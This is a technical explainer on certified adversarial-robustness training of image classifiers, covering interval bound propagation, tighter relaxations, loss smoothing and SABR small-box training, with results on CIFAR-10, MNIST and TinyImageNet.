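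Another theorem shows that boxes can grow when a layer is narrower than the input. Suppose a linear network compresses an input with many coordinates into k numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can reproduce every point exactly. A box around a point still grows, because it allows changes in every coordinate, including changes in directions in which the data never vary. When the k directions are random and the input has many coordinates, the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the smallest possible box around the outputs grows roughly in proportion to √k. With k = 20, the factors are about 12.7 and 3.5. A layer as wide as the input avoids the problem because it can copy the input unchanged.

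### How closely accuracy follows tightness

The experiments on width and depth agree with this theory. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks should fit the training images better. Tightness fell until seven layers and then rose. Width helped more consistently. When they made CNN7 two or four times as wide, certified accuracy on the test images rose in ten of eleven comparisons, by 0.09 to 1.16 points. The exception was IBP at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

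They also compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network. COLT combines an adversarial search with linear bounds, and IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier publications.

| Training | 2/255: standard | 2/255: tightness | 2/255: certified | 8/255: standard | 8/255: tightness | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
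| PGD | 81.2 | 0.001 | – | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At both radii, standard accuracy always falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, certified accuracy is highest for the IBP-R network, whose tightness is only 0.033, so a stronger verifier can succeed even where IBP is very imprecise. At 8/255, certified accuracy is highest for the two tightest networks.

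These results do not prove that tightness causes the loss of accuracy. The five methods also differ in how they attack the network, how they weight the IBP loss and presumably how many neurons they switch off, and the experiment does not vary tightness while holding the rest fixed. The sign restrictions are proven for linear networks in which IBP is exact. It is an empirical question how much accuracy a ReLU network loses to such restrictions when IBP is only close to exact, and the evidence is a correlation, though a strikingly regular one.

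### What interval bounds can certify in principle

If their size is unlimited, networks that IBP can certify are able to represent good classifiers, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't make the accuracy loss unavoidable. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020), which Jovanović and colleagues cite, proves that IBP-certified networks can approximate any continuous function to any precision. So if some continuous classifier is robust with a margin to spare, some ReLU network also classifies robustly and can be certified by IBP.

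According to Mao and colleagues, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* that IBP cannot be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility. One such point is the bottom of |x|, where the function switches from decreasing to increasing and inputs on either side give the same output.

The function |x| also shows how the two results fit together. One network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so IBP returns [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. More neurons can repair this. The network

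1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also equals |x| on [−1, 1], and IBP gives exactly [0, 1] because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values. But on the smaller box [−0.5, 0.5], IBP still returns [0, 1], twice the true range of [0, 0.5]. The repair works for one box and fails for another. The positive theorem allows a small error on every box, and the negative one excludes zero error on all of them, so the two do not conflict.

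Neither theorem settles what happens in practice. A network that approximates a function well and has precise interval bounds may need far more neurons than CNN7, and training has to find it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), cited by Mao and colleagues, found that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. But at a realistic width, a global optimum of the IBP loss is not necessarily an accurate classifier.

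### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Several groups have tried training with tighter bounds and usually got worse networks. This result is known as the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds should help if loose ones reduce accuracy.

Jovanović and colleagues tested it with IBP and four tighter methods. hBox carries exact linear expressions through stable ReLUs and uses intervals only for unstable ones. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN uses the same upper line, but its lower line is either zero or the input, whichever encloses the smaller area. CROWN-IBP (R) saves computation by using IBP for all intermediate layers and CROWN only for the final bounds.

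To measure precision, they applied each method to one normally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of certified images against the radius, and took the area under the curve. This score is different from propagation tightness. They then trained new networks with each method, using radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and certified each network with the method used to train it.

| Method | Precision score | MNIST, fully connected: certified | MNIST, convolutional: certified | CIFAR-10: certified | Loss continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity |
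|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 29.0 | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 20.0 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 24.3 | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 22.8 | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | out of memory | no | no |

IBP has the lowest precision score and trains the best network in all three settings. An exception to this pattern is FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP (R) beat IBP by 41.1% to 40.4% with the fully connected network. Among the tighter methods, too, tighter bounds do not always train a worse network.

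A short proof indicates that the problem lies in the search for weights. For any fixed network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, because each of its bounds is at least as tight. With the best weights for IBP, hBox would therefore certify at least as many images. A perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox, yet on the fully connected MNIST network hBox training ended 17 points lower. The proof applies to one fixed set of images, so worse generalisation to test images could explain part of the gap, but 17 points is a lot to attribute to that on MNIST.

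### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient descent fails with tighter bounds. One is discontinuity. Their example is a network with one adjustable weight w,

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1].

For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and IBP computes this exactly. The ReLU is unstable, so CROWN has to choose a line that bounds it from below. If w is zero or negative, CROWN uses the zero line, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly positive, it uses the input itself, and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises past 0. At w = 0.3, the gradient shows that the bound improves as w grows, but not that it is 1 on the other side of the jump. CROWN is tighter than IBP on average but not always, and in this example it is looser for positive w.

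The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along the gradient. With IBP, the bound is made of straight pieces. With DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of the upper line is u/(u − l), and u and l depend on the weights, so every ReLU layer introduces new fractions. In a network of B + 2 linear layers with M neurons each and ReLU layers between them, the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1). For three linear layers of 100 neurons, that is 60,000. This is a worst case, and most of the terms may hardly matter, but such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. In one test on an untrained network, DeepZ gave the tighter bound at every point along a line, but gradient descent stopped at a poor local maximum with DeepZ and reached a higher value with IBP.

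Part of the evidence for discontinuity comes from a controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues, who loosened IBP by widening every interval by ω on each side before each ReLU. In a second version, the extra width varied between 0 and ω and jumped repeatedly as the bounds changed. This made the second version discontinuous, though always tighter than the first. A parameter F set the number of jumps. With ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average over four runs. The discontinuous version certified 78.3% with F = 1, 68.0% with F = 100 and only 11.3% with F = 1,000, where training failed completely. With ω = 0.01, all versions certified between 85.4% and 86.2%.

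So jumps can ruin training when they are large and frequent, but a few can be worth accepting for tighter bounds. However, the experiment used artificial jumps, so it does not show how much of CROWN's deficit comes from its own jumps. The evidence that sensitivity harms training is weaker. DeepZ is continuous and still does worse than IBP, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter methods, but removing one unfavourable property often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

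### CROWN-IBP as a compromise

Mixing tight and loose bounds during training works better than using the tight ones throughout. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts with the bounds of CROWN-IBP (R) and gradually shifts the weight in the loss to plain IBP. In the CIFAR-10 results that Müller and colleagues list, CROWN-IBP is ahead of IBP at 2/255, with 71.52% standard and 53.97% certified accuracy against 66.84% and 52.85%. At 8/255 it is behind, with 46.29% and 33.38% against 48.94% and 34.97%.

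Those certificates at 2/255 used bounds that take little compute to calculate. When Müller and colleagues ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the published CROWN-IBP network, its certified accuracy rose to 58.19%. An IBP-trained CNN7 that Mao and colleagues certified with the same verifier reached 55.85%. The architectures differ, so the 2.34-point gap is only a rough guide, but tighter bounds seem to help at small radii if training stops relying on them before it ends.

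The paradox also appears with small boxes, where IBP makes much smaller errors. Müller and colleagues replaced the IBP bounds in SABR with CROWN-IBP bounds and tested the result on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Standard accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7%.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss causes the paradox, then changing the shape while keeping the tight bounds should remove it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this. In place of the loss L at the current weights θ, they minimise its average over randomly perturbed weights,

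L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ′) over θ′ drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ.

In the example with one weight, the bound jumps from 1 to nearly 0 at w = 0. For a small σ, about half of the random weights drawn around w = 0 fall on each side, so the smoothed bound is about one half there and changes gradually between 1 and nearly 0. Balauca and colleagues prove that smoothing makes the loss continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast. Smoothing also makes each local optimum less sharp.

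The amount of smoothing matters. On a small PGD-trained network, Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss along the gradient for DeepPoly, a bounding method mathematically identical to CROWN. An undesirable local minimum remained at σ = 10⁻⁶ but disappeared at σ = 5 · 10⁻⁵. At σ = 5 · 10⁻⁴ the loss was almost flat, so the useful minimum had disappeared too.

The average over all perturbed weights can't be computed exactly, so the paper uses two methods to estimate it. PGPE uses only the loss values at randomly perturbed weights. RGS uses gradients and requires far less computation. The table gives the certified accuracies from the paper's main illustration.

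| Bounds used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

IBP gives the best results with ordinary gradients, but with either kind of smoothing the ranking reverses and tighter bounds give better results. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between loss shape and accuracy, because smoothing changes only the gradients and not the bounds. Smoothing also made the IBP results worse, so the reversal can't be explained by a general improvement in training. Because smoothing reduces both discontinuity and sensitivity, the experiment does not separate their effects.

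The practical gain is small, with the best smoothed result 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training. Balauca and colleagues report that the advantage grows with network depth and that their methods beat the previous best ones in many settings when all use the same architecture. Difficult optimisation explains why training with tight bounds gives worse results than training with loose ones, but solving it would not necessarily close the much larger gap to adversarial training.

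The amount of computation is a further obstacle. PGPE has to evaluate the bounds for many perturbed copies of the network, and RGS is up to 40 times faster. The tight bounds themselves also take a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the network's depth for DeepPoly but only linearly for CROWN-IBP. In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, CROWN ran out of memory on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network even without smoothing.

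## How does training with a small box work?

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) attacks the network to find a high-loss input, then computes interval bounds for a small box that contains it. Müller and colleagues wanted to keep the IBP loss, which is easy to optimise, but avoid most of its error by starting from a smaller box. The box ratio λ sets the size of the box. As λ approaches 0, the method turns into adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP training on the full box.

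### One training step

For an image x with perturbation radius ε, SABR does the following:

1. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD in the full box from a random start, which gives an attack point x*.
3. Project x* onto the box of radius ε − τ around x, by clipping each coordinate. The result x′ is the centre of the small box.
4. Propagate the box with centre x′ and radius τ through the network with IBP, and compute the cross-entropy loss from the lower bounds on the margins.
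5. Update the weights by gradient descent on that loss, usually with a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

PGD takes eight steps. The first four have size 0.5ε, so together they can cross the whole box. The next three have size 0.05ε, and the last has size 0.005ε. If a pixel is close to black or white, SABR clips the full box to the valid range and shrinks the small box in proportion.

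The projection is necessary because attack points often lie on the edge of the full box, and a box centred there would stick out. Clipping moves each coordinate by at most τ, so the small box still contains the attack point. This places the SABR loss between two familiar quantities:

loss at the attack point ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss on the full box.

The true worst-case loss lies between the same two ends, but it can be higher or lower than the SABR loss.

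### The toy network again

The network f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) has a margin of 1 everywhere on [−1, 1], so PGD can end anywhere in that interval. Suppose it ends at x = 1. With ε = 1 and λ = 0.25, the small box has radius 0.25. The projection moves its centre to 0.75, so the box is [0.5, 1]. IBP gives the two neurons the intervals [2.5, 3] and [1.5, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

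| Region used for the loss | Lower bound on the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack point only | 1 | 0.313 |
| Small box [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Full box [−1, 1] | −1 | 1.313 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.313. IBP still doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, but on the small box this lowers its bound on the margin by 0.5 instead of 2.

The smaller error also changes how training affects the weights. In the variant f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − v · ReLU(x + 1), full-box IBP training pushes v towards zero with no gain in true robustness. If v is slightly below 1, the margin is smallest at x = −1. PGD finds that point, which gives the small box [−1, −0.5]. The lower bound is 1 − 0.5v for the small box and 1 − 2v for the full box. Near v = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to v is about 0.19 for the small box and 1.46 for the full box. Small-box training therefore still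 pushes towards removing a useful neuron, but nearly eight times more weakly.

### Why the error shrinks faster than the box

In this toy network the error is proportional to λ because no ReLU changes state. In a trained image network the error usually falls faster than λ, since most ReLUs are off for any given image. When a ReLU's input is negative, a small interval around it stays below zero, and the ReLU reduces its width to zero. If the interval is wide enough to cross zero, the part above zero passes through.

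Müller and colleagues prove that the mean output radius of a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly with the input radius if negative interval centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. They also work out a simple case. Suppose three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 1. For an input radius δ of at most 1, the mean output radius is then

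0.125δ² + 0.25δ.

Reducing δ by a factor of 4, from 1 to 0.25, lowers this value by a factor of 5.3, from 0.375 to 0.070. A deep network has several such layers in a row. In networks trained with SABR or IBP, the measured loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box. In an adversarially trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly because so many of the ReLUs were already unstable.

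Müller and colleagues also checked whether the SABR loss moves the weights in a direction that improves accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they compared the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05 and 0.56 for IBP. When they compared against the gradient of the loss on attacked images instead, the averages were 0.91 for SABR and 0.80 for IBP. They measured each loss on the network trained with it, so part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the losses.

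### What SABR takes from IBP training

Much of the training recipe comes from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Earlier IBP training on CIFAR-10 needed up to 3,200 epochs, mostly because the bounds were extremely loose at the start. In an untrained network, a layer with n inputs multiplies the mean interval width by n/2 times the mean absolute weight. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, this factor is √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

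They also add batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales its inputs to a stable mean and spread. They found that this leaves fewer neurons permanently off. While ε is still rising, they penalise intervals that are much wider than those at the input, and also a large imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target. SABR computes the ReLU penalty from the bounds of the small boxes.

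SABR starts with one epoch of ordinary training. Then ε rises from zero to its target over 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, or 20 on MNIST. Because λ stays fixed, the small box grows with the full box. Training then continues at the target radius, for a total of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 180 at 8/255.

These additions help considerably even without small boxes. With 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues raised the average standard accuracy of IBP training from 42.92% to 48.28% and certified accuracy from 30.57% to 34.42%. Müller and colleagues used Shi and colleagues' best run as their IBP baseline, so SABR's improvement over it comes on top of the better initialisation and regularisation.

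For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 only, SABR adds a step called ReLU shrinking. If a ReLU is unstable and its input has the upper bound u, IBP gives the output interval [0, u], while SABR uses [0, 0.8u]. This further reduces the growth of the intervals, but it also cuts off values that the neuron can take. The bound may therefore be wrong even for inputs inside the small box, and the SABR loss can fall below the loss at the attack point.

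### The cost of a step

If an ordinary training step takes time T, a SABR step with M attack steps takes about (M + 2)T, with MT for the attack and 2T for IBP, according to CTBENCH by Mao and colleagues. With eight attack steps, that is 10T, compared with 9T for PGD training and 2T for IBP training.

The measured slowdown relative to IBP was smaller than this fivefold estimate. SABR took 7 hours and 20 minutes for 180 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or about 147 seconds per epoch. Shi and colleagues estimated about 59 seconds per epoch for their IBP training on the same model of graphics card. A SABR run on TinyImageNet took over 57 hours.

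### An unsound loss and a sound certificate

The SABR loss gives no guarantee for inputs outside the small box, and the small box covers almost none of the full box. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the small box takes up λ^3072 of the full box's volume. For λ = 0.4, this is about 10^−1222. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255, which give about 10^−3072 and 10^−476.

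Covering the full box with small ones is infeasible, because at λ = 0.1 it would take 10^3072 small boxes per image. Researchers have used this approach for other kinds of perturbation, such as a sticker placed somewhere in the picture, where a manageable number of regions covers every case.

Volume is a poor measure of how much danger the small box misses. Even a box with λ = 0.99 would contain only about 4 · 10^−14 of the full box's volume, because each of the 3,072 coordinates multiplies the volume by 0.99. If the margin is a linear function of the input and there is only one wrong class, the margin's minimum over the full box is at a corner. PGD finds that corner and the small box contains it, so no input elsewhere in the full box has a lower margin.

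For small enough networks, an exact solver can compute the worst-case loss, so the SABR loss can be compared with it directly. Müller and colleagues did this for 100 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, using three-layer networks and λ = 0.1. The SABR bounds were often below the true worst case, but on average they were closer to it than the IBP bounds or the results of a PGD attack much stronger than the one in SABR. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's on a small network.

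None of this affects whether the certificates are valid. After training, Müller and colleagues checked the finished network on the full box with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that does not use λ, the attack points, the shrunken ReLUs or the training loss. If SABR missed an adversarial example, a sound verifier cannot certify that image, so the mistake lowers certified accuracy but does not produce a false certificate.

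The price is a longer verification, since IBP alone proves far less about a SABR network. MN-BaB needed around 28 hours for CIFAR-10.

### When the small box misses the worst input

The small box can miss the worst input if PGD gets stuck. Consider a network with the margin

g(x) = 1 − 0.5 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5)

on [−1, 1]. At x = −1 the margin is −0.5, so the network misclassifies that input and the worst-case loss is 0.974. But if PGD starts at a positive x, the gradient leads it to x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the small box is again [0.5, 1], and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. This is exactly the loss of the robust toy network above. The full-box IBP loss is also the same for both networks, 1.313, but it is too high for both, while the SABR loss is too low for the vulnerable one.

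Starts between −0.5 and 0 also fail to reach the adversarial example, because the margin is flat there and PGD does not move. Only starts below −0.5, a quarter of the total, lead to it. SABR draws a new start each time it trains on the image, so in this example it would find the adversarial example in about one epoch out of four. In 3,072 dimensions, the region from which PGD reaches an adversarial example can be a much smaller share of the box.

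The input with the highest loss may also differ from the inputs that the network misclassifies. Mao and colleagues point out that an attack on the cross-entropy loss can end on a correctly classified input even though the box contains misclassified ones. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and the margins are 0.1 and 0.1 at point A and −0.2 and 3 at point B. The network misclassifies only B, but the loss is higher at A (1.033) than at B (0.820) because A is close to both wrong classes. Even a perfect attack on the loss would return A, and a small box around A might not contain B.

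To test how much the box's position matters, Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and placed the box in different ways. The table gives the results for the first 1,000 test images.

| Position of the small box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Near the PGD attack point, projected (SABR) | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Near a one-step attack point | 80.8 | 58.2 |
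| Centred on the attack point, without projection | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| Random position in the full box | 84.1 | 28.3 |
| Centred on the original image | 82.5 | 27.4 |

Without an attack, certified accuracy fell by more than half, so a small box is not enough by itself. The attack's strength matters much less, since using a single step lowered certified accuracy by only 2.8 points. This suggests that PGD's occasional failures to find the worst input do limited harm at this radius. Leaving out the projection gave slightly higher certified accuracy, perhaps because the small box then also covers inputs outside the full box, but the difference was only nine images.

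### The original results

The next table compares SABR with the IBP results of Shi and colleagues, as Müller and colleagues reported them in 2022.

| Setting | λ | Standard accuracy, IBP → SABR | Certified accuracy, IBP → SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 98.84 → 99.23 | 97.95 → 98.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 97.67 → 98.75 | 93.10 → 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 66.84 → 79.24 | 52.85 → 62.84 |
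| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.94 → 52.38 | 34.97 → 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 25.92 → 28.85 | 17.87 → 20.46 |

SABR improved both standard and certified accuracy in every setting, which was unusual because methods that did well at small radii had tended to do badly at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gained 12.40 points of standard accuracy and 9.99 points of certified accuracy over IBP. It gained only 1.05 and 0.87 points over IBP-R, the best earlier method in that setting. But at 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy was over seven points higher than IBP-R's.

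At 8/255, SABR's certified gain over IBP is only 0.16 points, or 16 images out of 10,000, and even that depends on the verifier. The IBP baseline figures came from plain interval bounds, while SABR's came from MN-BaB. When Müller and colleagues also ran MN-BaB on the IBP network, its certified accuracy rose to 35.30%, slightly above SABR's. SABR's remaining advantage at this radius is about three points of standard accuracy. At 2/255, they had no published IBP network to recheck, but SABR's advantage there is too large to be due to the verifier. It was still 7.62 points after Mao and colleagues retuned both methods for CTBENCH.

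The box sizes help explain why the results differ between the two radii. The small box has a radius of 0.2/255 at 2/255 and 5.6/255 at 8/255. The latter is nearly three times the radius of the full box at 2/255. IBP makes large errors on a box of that size, so SABR at 8/255 keeps much of the over-regularisation it was designed to avoid.

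## How small should the box be?

A smaller box reduces the error in the training loss but leaves more for the verifier to prove. Published values of the box ratio λ range from 0.001 to 0.8 because the best value depends on the dataset, the perturbation radius and the verifier.

### Margin and radius in the loss

IBP returns an interval for each margin. If the interval for wrong class i has centre mᵢ and radius rᵢ, the lower bound on that margin is mᵢ − rᵢ, and the training loss is

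ln(1 + exp(r₁ − m₁) + exp(r₂ − m₂) + …).

Müller and colleagues interpret the two terms as separate goals. The centre mᵢ is roughly the network's margin at the middle of the small box, so raising it makes the network more accurate on an input near the attack point. The radius rᵢ limits how far the margin can fall elsewhere in the box, so lowering it makes the network more robust there.

The centre only approximates the margin at the middle because unstable ReLUs shift it. For example, a ReLU with the input interval [−1, 1] returns 0 at the middle of that interval, but its output interval [0, 1] is centred at 0.5. Linear layers and stable ReLUs cause no such shift. The split is therefore fairly accurate for networks trained with IBP or SABR, which have few unstable ReLUs, and much less accurate for adversarially trained networks.

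The wrong class with the largest value of rᵢ − mᵢ dominates the loss. If that value is positive, the loss exceeds it by at most ln n, where n is the number of classes. For ten classes, ln n is about 2.3.

The loss depends only on the difference rᵢ − mᵢ, so lowering the radius by 0.1 helps as much as raising the margin by 0.1. A smaller box ratio leaves less radius to remove. In the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), the centre is 1 for every box inside [−1, 1], and the radius is 2λ. If a change in the weights halves the radius, the lower bound rises by 1 on the full box but by only 0.25 on a small box with λ = 0.25. A change that raises the margin helps equally in both cases. With a small box, training therefore gains less from tightening the bounds and relatively more from classifying well. Müller and colleagues argue that these two goals usually conflict, because a locally robust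 network has to ignore fine detail that would help it classify.

The gradient comparison in the previous section is consistent with this. The cosine similarity with the ordinary loss gradient is 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05, an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.56 for IBP, an angle of about 56 degrees. Two random directions in the space of CNN7's more than ten million weights would be almost exactly perpendicular. So a step of IBP training also tends to improve accuracy, but much less directly than a step of SABR.

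### How a ReLU changes the radius

As the previous section explained, ReLUs usually make the radius term fall faster than λ. If the input interval of a ReLU has centre c and radius r, the output radius is

- 0 if c + r ≤ 0, because the ReLU is off throughout,
- (c + r)/2 if the interval contains zero in its interior,
- r if c − r ≥ 0, because the ReLU is on throughout.

The table applies this rule to a neuron centred at −1 and another centred at 1.

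| Input radius | Output radius, centre −1 | Output radius, centre 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

For the neuron centred at −1, raising the input radius from 1.5 to 2 doubles the output radius. For the neuron centred at 1, the output radius grows more slowly than the input radius. Averaged over the pair, the output radius is always half the input radius, so it grows linearly. Shi and colleagues assumed this kind of symmetry in their analysis of IBP training. It holds in an untrained network, but trained networks have more neurons with negative centres.

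The theorem of Müller and colleagues on faster-than-linear growth assumes that, at every distance z from zero, centres at −z are more common than centres at z. Its proof looks at what happens to the mean output radius when r rises slightly. Neurons with centres below −r contribute nothing to the increase, those between −r and r contribute half of it, and those above r contribute all of it. The slope of the mean output radius is therefore

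½ · P(−r < c < r) + P(c > r),

where P is the share of neurons in each range. As r keeps rising, neurons with centres at −r change from off to unstable, which raises their contribution from 0 to ½. Neurons with centres at r change from on to unstable, which lowers theirs from 1 to ½. The slope itself therefore changes at the rate

½ · [p(−r) − p(r)],

where p is the density of centres. The assumption makes this rate positive for every r. The slope keeps rising, so the curve bends upwards and always lies above its tangents.

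Having mostly negative centres doesn't guarantee that the mean output radius grows faster than the input radius. Suppose three quarters of the centres are at −3 and the rest at 1. Doubling the input radius from 1 to 2 then raises the mean output radius from 0.25 to only 0.375, because the neurons at −3 are still off. In the SABR network, 64.1% of ReLUs are off when the input is a single image, which shows that negative centres outnumber positive ones overall, but not at every distance from zero.

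For a very small box, a ReLU layer multiplies the mean radius by the share of active neurons, which is 0.36 in the SABR network. For a very large box, almost every ReLU is unstable and the factor approaches 0.5. On these averages, one ReLU layer makes the bounds at most 1.4 times wider than if they grew linearly with the box. These factors multiply across the layers of a deep network, so the radius term can shrink much faster than the box.

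### What happens as λ falls

Müller and colleagues trained SABR networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and tested each on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They certified the networks with plain interval bounds (Box), the linear bounds of DeepPoly and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. They also attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts.

Standard accuracy and empirical robust accuracy both rose as λ fell. Certified accuracy depended on the verifier:

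- At λ = 1, which is ordinary IBP training, the three verifiers gave nearly the same result.
- With Box, certified accuracy dropped quickly as λ fell, although training had used the same kind of bounds.
- With DeepPoly, it dropped more slowly, but it never benefited from the more accurate networks.
- With MN-BaB, it first rose and then fell.

The rise and fall depend on the undecided images, for which there is neither a successful attack nor a proof:

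certified accuracy = empirical robust accuracy − share of undecided images.

A smaller box increases both terms on the right. Certified accuracy rises as long as the network's robust accuracy grows faster than the share of robust inputs the verifier can't certify, and it peaks where the two grow at the same rate. Past the peak, empirical robust accuracy still rises, so the fall in certified accuracy comes from missing proofs, not successful attacks.

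The CTBENCH results of Mao and colleagues illustrate this with figures for the full test set.

| CIFAR-10 setting | λ | Standard | Empirical robust | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 1 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.1 | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72.4 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 1 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 0.20 |
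| SABR, 8/255 | 0.7 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 | 0.77 |

At 2/255, switching from IBP to SABR raised empirical robust accuracy by 9.46 points and the share of undecided images by only 1.84 points. Switching from SABR to PGD raised empirical robust accuracy by another 6.85 points, but almost no images could then be certified. At 8/255, switching from IBP to SABR raised empirical robust accuracy by 0.63 points and the share of undecided images by 0.57 points, so certified accuracy barely improved.

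These rows differ in more than λ. At 2/255, for example, Mao and colleagues weighted the SABR loss by 0.7 and the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image by 0.3. They found that such a mixture can improve standard and certified accuracy considerably when the radius is small. They also varied λ for SABR at 2/255, and their curves have the same shape as those of Müller and colleagues. Lowering λ improves both standard and certified accuracy up to a point. Lowering it further continues to raise standard accuracy, but certified accuracy falls steeply.

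### Why the best λ varies

The choice of verifier can change which of two training methods looks better. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified the networks with CROWN, whose linear bounds are the same as DeepPoly's. The IBP network reached 53.21% certified accuracy and the SABR network, with λ = 0.1, only 46.29%. With branch-and-bound, the order reverses. Müller and colleagues certified 62.84% for their SABR network with the same settings. No verifier could certify more than 57.50% for the retrained IBP network, because it misclassified all the other images or an attack succeeded on them. So someone who can compute only linear bounds should train on a larger box than someone with a branch-and-bound verifier and a few days of computing time.

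Müller and colleagues found further evidence for this when they computed the loss over the full box for an IBP network and a SABR network trained with λ = 0.05. With interval bounds, the loss was much higher for the SABR network. Switching to DeepPoly bounds reduced the SABR network's loss considerably but didn't reduce the IBP network's at all, because training on the full box had left nothing for a tighter method to improve.

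The perturbation radius matters because the verifier has to cover the full box, whatever λ was used in training. A ReLU in the first layer is stable over a box of radius r only if its input at the centre of the box is further from zero than r times the sum of its absolute weights. For the same weights, that distance is four times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255. Training with λ = 0.1 penalises an unstable ReLU only within a tenth of that distance, so many ReLUs that are stable in training are unstable for the verifier. Branch-and-bound can often resolve them in time at 2/255, but at 8/255 there are too many, and the error from approximating each one is larger.

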